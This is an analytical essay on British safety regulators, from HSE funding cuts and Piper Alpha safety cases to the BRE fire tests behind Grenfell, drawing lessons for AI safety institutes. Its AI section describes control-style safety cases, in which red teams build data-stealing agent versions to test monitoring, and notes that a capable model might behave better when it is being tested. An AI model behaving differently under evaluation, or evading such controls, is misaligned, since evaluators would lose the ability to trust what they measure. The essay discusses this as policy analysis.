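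HSE could still have made a real difference. If the rate of fatal injury had kept falling at 3.5 percent a year, it would have dropped by about 80 percent instead of 88. The rate in 2019/20 would then have been about two thirds higher, with dozens more deaths every year. The comparison is rough, because the figures from the 1960s covered fewer people and the old trend might not have continued. Spence put more weight on non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4 percent a year in Britain after 1986/87 and by 2 to 3 percent in most of the countries he compared. Adjusted for the mix of industries, Britain's rate of fatal injury in 2018 was also about half the European Union's average. He concluded that the Robens system deserved part of the credit for the improvement in safety, especially for non-fatal injuries. That seems right, though HSE has tended to claim a good deal more.

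He could not reach a conclusion about illness, which is a much bigger problem. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as many as accidents do. These people breathed in asbestos or silica decades ago, so their deaths are a poor measure of how well HSE works today. Stress is rising too, though this may be partly because people have become more willing to report it. The campaigning magazine Hazards reports HSE's finding that in 2024/25, 964,000 workers had stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work. An inspector can spot an unguarded saw in a minute, but finding out whether a call centre is making its staff ill takes much longer.

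### Less money, and bills for the firms at fault

The 2010 coalition government decided to cut HSE's funding by 35 percent by 2015, as Personnel Today's *Unions slam 35% cut to HSE budget* reported. The union Prospect, which represents inspectors, calculated that funding in 2021–22 was 43 percent lower than in 2009–10 after inflation. The BBC story *Workplace accidents increasingly ignored by UK safety regulator*, archived by News Sniffer, gives Prospect's figures for HSE's staff: 4,200 in 2003, 3,700 in 2010 and 2,400 in 2022. Many staff had lost 20 to 25 percent of their pay in real terms, and because HSE had too few people, it was dropping investigations that its own rules required.

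Prospect has an interest in arguing for more staff and better pay, but HSE also acknowledged the pressure. In the British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure*, Albon says that finances "remain challenging" and that getting money from three departments is complicated, though she also thought HSE had achieved its planned savings.

The fatal injury rate stopped falling at about the time the cuts began and has been broadly flat for most of the years since. Illness and working days lost followed a similar pattern. This is consistent with the cuts having done harm, but Spence was careful not to draw that conclusion, and there are other explanations. By 2010 most of the mines and heavy factories had already closed, so there was less improvement to come from workers moving to safer jobs. Only a comparison with similar countries that kept their inspectors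 would help separate the causes.

In October 2012 HSE began charging firms for its time when an inspector found a breach serious enough to notify them in writing. This "fee for intervention" was £124 an hour at first, and HSE (2026) announced another rise from April 2026. The principle is that those who create risks should pay for regulating them, which seems fairer than charging taxpayers or careful firms.

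The scheme, though, gives managers who used to ask visiting inspectors for advice a reason to keep quiet, because the conversation could lead to a bill. It also gives HSE a financial interest in finding breaches. Martin Temple, then chairman of the manufacturers' organisation EEF, reviewed HSE for the government in 2013. He found almost universal support for the 1974 Act but warned that the fees had damaged HSE's reputation for impartiality. Disputes over the bills at first went to a panel made up mostly of HSE staff. HSE replaced it with an independent panel in 2017, after the services company OCS challenged the original one in court.

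An AI safety institute that charged developers for testing would face a milder version of the problem. The fee would be harmless if every developer paid it for every test, but it would cause trouble if the institute earned more when it found something wrong, or if developers could choose a cheaper tester.

### The nuclear inspectors leave

HSE's nuclear inspectors license and inspect power stations, fuel plants and the sites where Britain builds its nuclear weapons. Interest in nuclear power declined from the 1980s, universities trained fewer nuclear engineers, and the remaining inspectors grew older. In the 2000s the government decided it wanted new nuclear power stations, so companies planning to build them would compete with HSE for the same few specialists.

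Inspectors were civil servants, and civil service pay could not match the industry's. *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011), an assessment by the Department of Energy and Climate Change, describes the government's first attempts to fill the posts. The government approved large pay rises for inspectors in 2007 and again in 2008/9, and HSE opened offices in London and Cheltenham to be closer to likely recruits. Many more inspectors joined, but a substantial number of posts stayed empty.

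In December 2008 a review by the financier Tim Stone recommended giving the nuclear regulator its own governing body and more freedom over money and staff. A first attempt to legislate ran out of time before the 2010 election. In April 2011 the inspectorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), at first an agency of HSE. On 1 April 2014 ONR (2014) announced that it had become a public corporation under the Energy Act 2013. Its staff are no longer civil servants, so it can pay them more. The nuclear industry covers most of ONR's costs through charges, so the higher salaries cost the taxpayer little.

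Pay was only part of the reason. Ministers legally held some of the powers that HSE's nuclear staff used in practice, particularly over security, and the Act transferred these to ONR. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan had also made the independence of regulators a more urgent issue internationally.

The department estimated that the change would bring a net benefit of £25.7 million over ten years, within a range from a loss of £21.3 million to a gain of £100.1 million. Much of the benefit was supposed to come from avoiding a month's delay to the first new reactor, which the department expected to open in 2018. That reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, is still under construction, which shows the limits of such calculations. The staffing argument was sounder. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022) found that ONR was doing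 its job effectively and that its independent form still suited it.

UK AISI recruits in a similar market and is inside a government department, as the nuclear inspectors once were. The inspectors' experience suggests that special pay within the civil service helps, since the rises of 2007 and 2008/9 brought people in, but may not be enough when industry is expanding. Making the inspectorate fully independent took more than five years from Stone's report and required an Act of Parliament. ONR could also charge its costs to an industry that cannot operate without its licence. AI developers do not need a licence from UK AISI, so the Treasury would have to provide the money.

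When ONR left HSE, it kept the same parent ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions, which had no stake in nuclear power. ONR's annual report (2026) records that its sponsorship would pass to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on 1 August 2026. The change is administrative, and ONR still makes its own regulatory decisions, but its sponsor is now the department responsible for getting new nuclear power stations built.

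## Piper Alpha: moving safety away from the ministry that promoted production

The nuclear inspectors' new sponsor is a ministry that wants more nuclear power, but the inspectors still belong to a separate body. Offshore oil had no such separation until 1991, because the Department of Energy both licensed companies to extract oil and gas from the North Sea and inspected their platforms for safety. On 6 July 1988 one of those platforms, Piper Alpha, exploded, killing 167 people.

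### How the platform burned

Occidental Petroleum, an American company, operated the Piper Alpha platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Two pumps on the platform sent condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, into a pipeline. On the day of the explosion, one pump was out of service for maintenance. Workers had removed its pressure safety valve and closed the gap with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and tried to restart the pump under maintenance. Condensate escaped and exploded.

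Anyone doing maintenance needed a permit to work, a form meant to tell everyone else which equipment was unsafe to use. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the failure of this system was not an isolated mistake. Vielvoye (1990) reported in an oil industry magazine that the inquiry also heard complaints about how little one shift told the next. The same weakness had drawn criticism after a fatal accident in September 1987. In a speech 30 years after the disaster, Cullen said that such warning signs frequently come before major accidents.

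The explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. The diesel fire pumps did not start because Occidental kept them on manual control during diving work. Scale had also blocked many of the sprinkler heads. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, where nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out, and smoke killed most of those who stayed. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses to the sea, or jumped.

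### What Cullen found about the inspectors

The government had regulated offshore safety badly from the start. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how ministers in 1964, wanting gas quickly, copied the terms of onshore licences from 1935. The only penalty for ignoring a safety instruction seems to have been loss of the licence, which was too drastic for ordinary breaches. After a drilling rig sank in 1965, killing 13 people, Parliament passed an Act in 1971 to allow detailed rules. Officials took about eight years to write the full set, and the rules on controlling wells came last, in 1980. That year a committee considered who should regulate offshore safety, and most of its members preferred the Department of Energy to HSE.

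The department's inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. They missed obvious faults, and Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety. He blamed this partly on persistent understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted whether visits of this kind could ever show how well a company managed safety. Checking a sample of equipment would not reveal, for example, that the night shift doesn't read the permits.

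Hansard (1990) records the argument about staffing when the report came out. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and had left nine of its 46 safety posts vacant. John Wakeham, the Energy Secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. He said the department had struggled to recruit because of stiff competition for the same skills and had raised inspectors' pay by 23 percent.

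Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had not based the transfer on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, although people usually remember Piper Alpha as proof that one ministry cannot both promote an industry and police it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the findings on the inspections support him, because too few inspectors doing the wrong kind of inspection would have failed in any ministry. Still, a conflict of interest can affect the budget, since a department focused mainly on production may neglect to hire inspectors without anybody telling the existing ones to be lenient with the oil companies.

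### The safety case

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on 12 November 1990, the day it published his report. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to a new division of HSE in 1991. Much of the department's safety staff moved too, so at first the parent organisation and leadership changed more than the staff did. In March 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the government was recruiting more inspectors and training them to examine how companies manage safety.

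Cullen's other main remedy was the safety case, and British rules for dangerous factories already required something similar. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of each installation to submit a safety case to HSE by November 1993. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without a case that HSE had accepted.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides one into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a platform operator must show that its crew could survive a gas fire. The objective might be that a refuge protects 200 people for two hours. The argument would break this into smaller claims, for example that the walls resist the heat, the ventilation closes before smoke enters, and the crew can reach the refuge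 and then the lifeboats. The evidence would include fire tests, calculations and timed drills. The scope would state the conditions under which the case holds, including a crew of 200 and working shut-off valves on the pipelines. If the operator later adds 50 beds, the case no longer holds and must be revised.

An offshore safety case must also describe how the company manages and audits safety, and show that it has reduced the risks from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable.

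#### How a regulator examines one

*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) describes how HSE assessed safety cases. Specialists read each case and raised their doubts informally, then in written "issue notes". Level 1 notes covered problems the operator had to solve before HSE would accept the case, and level 2 notes covered problems that might prevent acceptance. By March 1995 HSE had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes. In a sample, about 45 percent concerned engineering, 40 percent the analysis of hazards and 15 percent management. A manager then recommended whether to accept the case, and later inspections were based on the assessment.

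Some notes led to expensive work, including the replacement of six mooring lines on one floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case after HSE questioned whether the risks were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

Assessors need to know about fires, steel structures, wells and ships, and they have to be good at questioning numbers. Suppose an operator expects a serious gas leak once in ten years, a 1 in 100 chance that a leak ignites, and a 1 in 10 chance that the fire water fails. Multiplying these gives an uncontrolled fire once in 10,000 years, but only if an explosion does not make the fire water more likely to fail. On Piper Alpha the power, the control room and the fire water all failed soon after the first explosion. If an explosion always disables the water, the answer becomes once in 1,000 years. An assessor could not find this mistake by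 checking the arithmetic and would have to know how platforms fail.

HSE was also short of time. By the end of March 1995, with eight months left, it had accepted only 89 of the 216 cases it had received for existing installations. An official acknowledges in Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE accepted many cases on the basis of improvements that had not yet been made.

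### Did it make the North Sea safer?

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the risks at 13 installations before and after the work that their operators had planned. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19, with most of the reduction coming from three old platforms. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the operators had calculated them, some of the work was still to be done, and HSE thought other influences had contributed. The industry's spending on compliance is better documented, and came to between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

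Oil and gas leaks are a better measure of safety than deaths, because most leaks do no harm and there are enough of them to count. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, studied leaks between 1995 and 2011, allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of installations. Leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year, or about 40 percent over the period. Their data start when the regime was nearly complete, so they cannot compare it with what came before. The trend also stopped being statistically significant when they added the price of oil, which affects how much companies spend. The study therefore does not establish that safety cases caused the decline.

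The decline has continued. Leaks averaged about 215 a year between 1992 and 2012, and HSE (2022) counted 91 in 2021, although Britain was producing much less oil by then. HSE counted four deaths offshore in the ten years to 2021. Provisional figures from OEUK, the industry's trade body, show no major leaks in 2024 or 2025 and a fall in significant leaks from 27 to 19 (*Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4*, 2026).

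Britain has had no disaster like Piper Alpha in the 38 years since, which is encouraging but not conclusive. British offshore production had been running for 21 years by 1988. If the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 21 years, the chance of going 38 years without another would still be about one in six (e^(−38/21)).

Offshore inspection results are worse than the accident figures would suggest. Astutis, a training company, reports that HSE, the regulator, rated 30 percent of the topics it inspected offshore in 2024 as poor or worse. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) lists poor isolation as one of the main causes of leaks. Isolation means closing equipment off safely before somebody works on it, and failure to do this is roughly what went wrong with Piper Alpha's pump.

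The safety case probably contributed to the improvement. It forced companies to find out what could destroy each platform, and in the 1995 evaluation managers said that knowing HSE would test the case had started useful arguments inside their firms. Nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the 1988 shock, newer equipment and the other rules that followed.

### Paper safety

Operators complained early on about paperwork, and HSE's own figures partly support them. In the sample HSE analysed, only about 10 percent of issue notes led to a tangible improvement, while the rest ended with a clarification or more information.

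A more serious objection is that the author of a safety case, who is paid to argue that a system is safe, will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made this argument for years. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and do little to make them true.

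The standard example of a poor safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident in 2009, found that BAE had left more than 40 percent of the listed hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. He called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Most of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

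Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He thought a competent one would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft, so he blamed how the aircraft's safety case was produced. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed the usual faults, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and assuming from the outset that the system is safe. He had recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases", and wanted them to be short and written by the people who run the system.

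Defenders of the offshore regime can also point out that HSE is independent of the operators and can refuse a safety case, whereas the Nimrod's was written and approved by organisations that all wanted it finished. This is the better reply, but it only works if the regulator has enough good assessors. The law scholar Rena Steinzor suggested that BP's familiarity with safety cases in the North Sea had contributed to its attitude to risk before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Paterson, who discusses her view, thought safety cases were a sound approach that needed improvement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

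### Three American separations

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power from 1954. In the early 1970s its critics, including some of its own scientists, accused it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with the old commission's regulatory staff and rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude. Later governments can also weaken a separation. A 2024 Act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

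The FAA's change was much smaller. After a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people in May 1996, Congress removed "promoting" aviation from the agency's duties but kept "encouraging and developing" it. The legislators who negotiated the text said they wanted to address a public perception and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. Twenty years later the FAA handed Boeing the final approval of MCAS, which suggests that the wording had made little difference.

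The Minerals Management Service leased American waters to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 19 May, with the well still leaking, the Interior Secretary ordered the service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. All three remained in his department. New rules required offshore companies to have a safety management system, but the United States did not adopt safety cases. In 2016 Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

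These cases suggest that separation alone achieves little. In Britain the transfer came with a new legal duty on operators, more inspectors and heavy spending by industry, and safety improved. In the American cases the reformers mostly moved or renamed the same functions. The American AI centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and UK AISI's parent department has merged with the business ministry. Moving either institute elsewhere would remove one source of pressure but would not give it the power to refuse anything.

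### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it might be able to, but monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
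- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved, and that has begun to happen. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company therefore had to argue that its safeguards worked, rather than rely on an inability argument.

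UK AISI has mostly worked on what a good safety case would look like. In January 2025 its researchers and the non-profit Redwood Research published a sketch of a control argument for an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal data. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to steal data, and the company measures how often its controls stop them. The argument then depends on whether the red team tried hard enough and whether the controls work as well in real use as in the tests. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's cyber tests in 2026 went wrong because the company mistakenly believed the test environment had no internet connection. In May 2025 UK AISI published another sketch, which relies on training models by having them debate each other and identifies the unsolved research problems its argument depends on.

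AI companies have used the idea of a safety case more loosely. Most of them publish a safety framework, which is a general policy for dealing with dangerous abilities, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses the frameworks as a reference point. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must show both that a company complies with its framework and why compliance makes the model safe. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has called for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability, and the company later extended this to some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic comes closer to a real safety case in its risk reports, where it argues that the chance of serious sabotage by its models is low. METR has reviewed these reports and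 published its disagreements.

Assessing risk is harder for AI than for offshore platforms. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues limit the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million per year. Nobody can calculate that chance for an AI model, so their example relies on tests of dangerous abilities instead. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, adds that in mature fields the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment. A capable AI model might behave better because it is being tested, which an oil platform cannot do.

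Clymer and colleagues suggested guarding against paper safety by reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that somebody has the job of arguing that the model is dangerous. METR's reviews do a little of this, but Anthropic chooses whether to invite them, and its managers still decide whether to release the model. The Nimrod's safety case had the same flaw, since the people who accepted it were the ones who wanted it accepted.

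The EU has come closest to Cullen's arrangement. Developers that signed the safety chapter of its code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must report to the AI Office on why the risks of each of their most advanced models are acceptable. But developers can release a model without the Office's acceptance, and the Office has few people to assess the reports.

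## The Building Research Establishment: a state laboratory that was privatised

The government kept HSE's laboratory at Buxton even after ministers began to see it as a possible source of revenue, but in 1997 it sold the Building Research Establishment (BRE), its laboratory for building materials and fire safety. BRE continued to advise ministers while manufacturers paid it to test their products. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The insulation foam behind the tower's new cladding had passed a fire test at BRE three years earlier.

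### From public laboratory to company

The Building Research Station opened in 1921, when Britain needed houses quickly after the First World War and builders were trying unfamiliar materials. In 1972 it merged with the state's fire and timber laboratories to form the Building Research Establishment (BRE). Its scientists studied collapses and fires, and the government used their findings when it wrote building regulations.

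In March 1997 John Major's government sold BRE to a group led by its own managers. A charity became the owner, so there were no shareholders expecting dividends, but BRE now had to win enough work to cover its costs. Some of that work came from government contracts and some from manufacturers who needed tests and certificates.

BRE kept much of its public role. It drafted amendments to the official fire safety guidance and ran the public consultations on them. It had also designed Britain's large fire test for cladding and published the criteria for passing, and for many years nobody else in the country could run it. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire described how closely BRE and the housing ministry overlapped. Brian Martin, a former building control officer, joined BRE in 1999 and for nine years split his time about equally between BRE and the ministry, where he worked on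 the same guidance. He then moved to the ministry full-time.

### How a failed wall passed

The guidance stated that insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall should be "of limited combustibility", which rules out plastic foam. Alternatively, a complete wall, with its insulation, outer panels and fire barriers, could qualify by passing the large test. In this test, technicians light a stack of timber in an opening at the foot of a wall about nine metres high, to imitate a fire bursting out of a window. Sensors measure the temperature at two heights above the opening. The wall fails if the relevant sensors record more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds in the first 15 minutes.

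Celotex, a British subsidiary of the French company Saint-Gobain, wanted to sell its foam for use on tall buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry reconstructed the fire tests from emails, delivery notes and the camera on a technician's helmet. In the first test, on 14 February 2014, the foam was behind fibre-cement panels 8 millimetres thick. The BRE technician in charge, Philip Clark, stopped the test after 26 minutes because flames had risen above the top of the wall. The camera recorded him saying that he had "seen worse", and he then switched it off.

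Celotex then changed the design. It used thicker, 12-millimetre panels with narrower gaps between them, and added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the upper sensors and at the top of the wall. Thinner panels in a different colour covered these boards to keep the surface roughly level, which left a red band across the wall. The wall passed the test on 2 May 2014. The extra boards protected the wall where BRE was measuring it, and no builder would have used them there on a real tower.

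BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that Clark had known about them and deliberately left them out to help Celotex, but he denied this. One photograph in the report showed the white boards, and Celotex asked BRE to remove it. BRE kept the photograph, but the two colleagues who checked the report never asked what the white layer was. A shorter report, which gave the official classification, had no photographs. Celotex abridged it further and sent that version to customers, including Harley, which installed Grenfell's cladding.

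Anyone who read these reports would have thought that an ordinary wall containing the foam had passed. Even an honest pass would have covered only that combination of materials. Celotex explained this limit in its brochure but advertised the foam as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products*, a certificate from the body representing council building inspectors then wrongly stated that the foam could be called a material of limited combustibility. At Grenfell, the foam was installed behind aluminium panels filled with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The test had used fibre-cement panels, so it was no evidence about that wall.

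Celotex has replied that the staff involved have left, and that the system passed a repeat test without the extra boards after the fire. If so, the thicker panels may have been enough to pass by themselves. The inquiry had also found in 2019 that the polyethylene panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, with the foam contributing. The misleading report therefore probably did not make Grenfell's wall deadly. But it helped a combustible product enter a market from which the guidance was supposed to exclude it, and customers in 2014 had no repeat test to consult.

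### Why the laboratory gave way

The inquiry found no evidence that Clark had anything to gain personally. It put much of the blame on management in its conclusions about BRE, which The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* reprints at length. Clark ran the test hall for ten years, yet BRE never trained him in independence or discussed with him how much advice he could give a client. BRE's procedures required staff to compare each test wall with its drawings, but nobody had taught them to read architectural drawings. BRE argued in its reports that the design of a test wall was entirely up to the client. That is reasonable, since clients know what they want to sell, but BRE could still have recorded exactly what it tested.

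Celotex's competitor Kingspan also benefited. In December 2007 a wall containing its K15 foam failed a fire test disastrously. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the foam had kept burning after the fire beneath it was out, but the report stated only that the wall as a whole had failed, as Kingspan wished. In November 2014 the National House Building Council, the largest private building inspector, asked BRE about Kingspan's more recent tests. BRE would not discuss them because client results were confidential. The inspectors worked out that at least one wall must have failed, but continued to accept K15 on some tall buildings.

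The inquiry concluded that at BRE "scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability". BRE had no British rival for the large test, so the usual explanation for lenient testing, that strict testers lose clients to competitors, doesn't quite fit. But its clients could decide not to test at all. After the first failure, one Celotex manager did not expect the company to pay for another attempt. A laboratory that depends on fees has a reason to encourage a client in that position, and over the years its staff will also come to know and like the people they deal with.

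In a statement, BRE welcomed the inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, and expressed sympathy for the bereaved and survivors. It promised to review the recommendations and work with the government on a new testing regime. The statement did not address any of the specific findings about BRE's tests.

### A ministry that shelved its own evidence

BRE's government work went wrong in a different way. In 1999 a cladding fire at Garnock Court, a tower block in Scotland, killed a resident. A parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding be non-combustible or pass the large-scale test, and said the government should not wait for a fire to kill many people before acting. The ministry instead made the large-scale test optional and kept accepting panels rated Class 0, a rating based on small-scale surface tests that a panel with a combustible core can pass.

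In 2001, in another experiment paid for by the ministry, BRE tested a wall with polyethylene-filled aluminium panels, the kind later used at Grenfell. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the flames were 20 metres high after five minutes, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff put the fire out. Two senior BRE scientists realised that such panels did not belong on tall buildings. But in their 2002 report to the ministry, they said only that the panels had met Class 0 despite performing badly in other tests, and that this might need further consideration. The scientists thought the ministry should decide what to do, while the official in charge thought BRE should explain what the results meant. The ministry left the rating in its guidance and did not publish the results until after the Grenfell inquiry had begun.

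In the same series of tests, seven of 11 products sold as Class 0 did not achieve it. Neither BRE nor the ministry told the manufacturers or trading standards.

BRE also had a contract to study real fires and warn the ministry if its rules were failing. The budget stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, which allowed about 15 minutes for each fire, mostly spent reading news reports. Every final report between 2001 and 2015 repeated a paragraph confirming that the rules were effective. In November 2012 officials told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations. Ministers were cutting regulation at the time, and officials believed that any new safety rule would have to be offset by removing others.

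In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people, and BRE sent investigators. Martin ended their work within a month, before they had tested any of the panels. The investigators were disappointed, but BRE never objected in writing.

The ministry had no fire scientists, so it depended on a contractor that hesitated to give unwelcome advice, and it had nobody who could recognise the danger in a cautious report. An agency that buys its expertise still needs a few experts on staff, if only to know what to ask for.

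### Would a state laboratory have done better?

BRE made one of its worst mistakes before the sale. In April 1991 a fire climbed the full height of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block on Merseyside, through plastic cladding installed under a government scheme. All the residents escaped. BRE's report recommended better barriers in the gap behind the panels but did not mention that the panels had burned. The inquiry thought the investigators had probably taken Class 0 to mean non-combustible, an error that BRE repeated for years. The press office of the ministry, which was BRE's customer, also asked for the fire to be played down, so state ownership did not protect BRE from a customer who disliked bad news.

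Three years later Raymond Connolly, a scientist at the still state-owned BRE, tested ten full-scale cladding systems. On one with Class 0 panels, the flames reached roof level within 15 minutes. He correctly concluded that small-scale tests were an inadequate guide to how a whole wall would burn. The ministry had put the recommendations of the mistaken Knowsley report into its guidance, but it kept Class 0 in the guidance after Connolly's report. State ownership did not ensure that BRE's science was good, or that the ministry would act on it when it was.

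Privatisation still added a problem, which was that BRE's staff now depended on companies such as Celotex and Kingspan for their wages. The staff of the old laboratory could be careless or timid, but they did not have that dependence. Better evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants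 cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not separate the effect of payment from that of rechecking.

Assigning manufacturers to laboratories at random would have achieved little in Britain, where BRE was the only laboratory. Publishing every test result would probably have helped more, because Celotex and Kingspan relied on customers not knowing about their failed tests. Both measures would also suit the audits of AI developers that the FRONTIER Act would require.

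The inquiry wanted a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 2 report government response*, ministers agreed to create the regulator but not to let it certify products, because that would give it its own conflict of interest. The objection is sensible, because a regulator that has certified a product will be slow to admit that it is dangerous. But the decision leaves testing with laboratories that manufacturers pay.

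### The Building Safety Regulator

The government had by then begun to rebuild its ability to check tall buildings. A 2018 review by Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, led to the Building Safety Act 2022, which set up the Building Safety Regulator inside HSE. Since October 2023, developers in England have needed the regulator's approval before they start building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high (Gateway Two), and again before anyone moves in (Gateway Three). The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks and on work to existing ones within eight.

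HSE had experienced inspectors, but few of them had approved the design of a tower block. For each application, the regulator had to assemble a team of fire engineers, structural engineers and building inspectors, many of them from councils and private firms that were also short of such people. By 2025, approval for a new block typically took around nine months. The regulator blamed poor applications, and many did fail to explain how the building would meet the rules. Developers complained, probably rightly, that nobody had told them clearly what a good application looked like.

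In January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of HSE and into a new body under the housing ministry. It had already brought in new leaders from the London Fire Brigade and begun hiring more specialists. The queue then started to shrink. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reported in June that the regulator had ruled on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks.

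But waiting times in the autumn were still 33 weeks, around three or four times the target, according to Loc (2026) in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*. This may be consistent with the better news in June, because a regulator records long waits while it clears its oldest cases. In November Simmons (2026) argued in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* that uncertainty over approvals was still delaying the rebuilding of damaged homes and adding to the cost of housing people elsewhere. The first new blocks are only now approaching final approval, the last stage, according to Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*.

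Caution can also make people less safe. Replacing dangerous cladding on a tall block needs the regulator's approval, so families live with the cladding for longer while they wait for a decision. Loc counted 4,697 blocks under monitoring for possible cladding work, 12 percent more than in January.

If HSE loses factory inspectors, it visits fewer factories and those it misses keep working, perhaps less safely, but if a body that must approve every project lacks staff, the projects stop. Developers and ministers then press it to go faster, and it may lose some of its independence. The Building Safety Regulator has moved from a parent ministry with no stake in housing to the one that has promised 1.5 million new homes and that shelved BRE's test results. This resembles how offshore safety was regulated before Piper Alpha, although the Building Safety Regulator has its own board and legal duties.

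HSE handled the change better with offshore safety cases in the 1990s. Existing platforms kept operating for two years while it read their cases, so slow assessments did not shut down the industry. If Parliament ever gives UK AISI the power to approve AI models, the institute could start the same way, by assessing models already on the market and setting a date after which new ones need permission. It would then learn how many assessors it needs before any release depends on them.

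## National laboratories: state-owned science run by contractors

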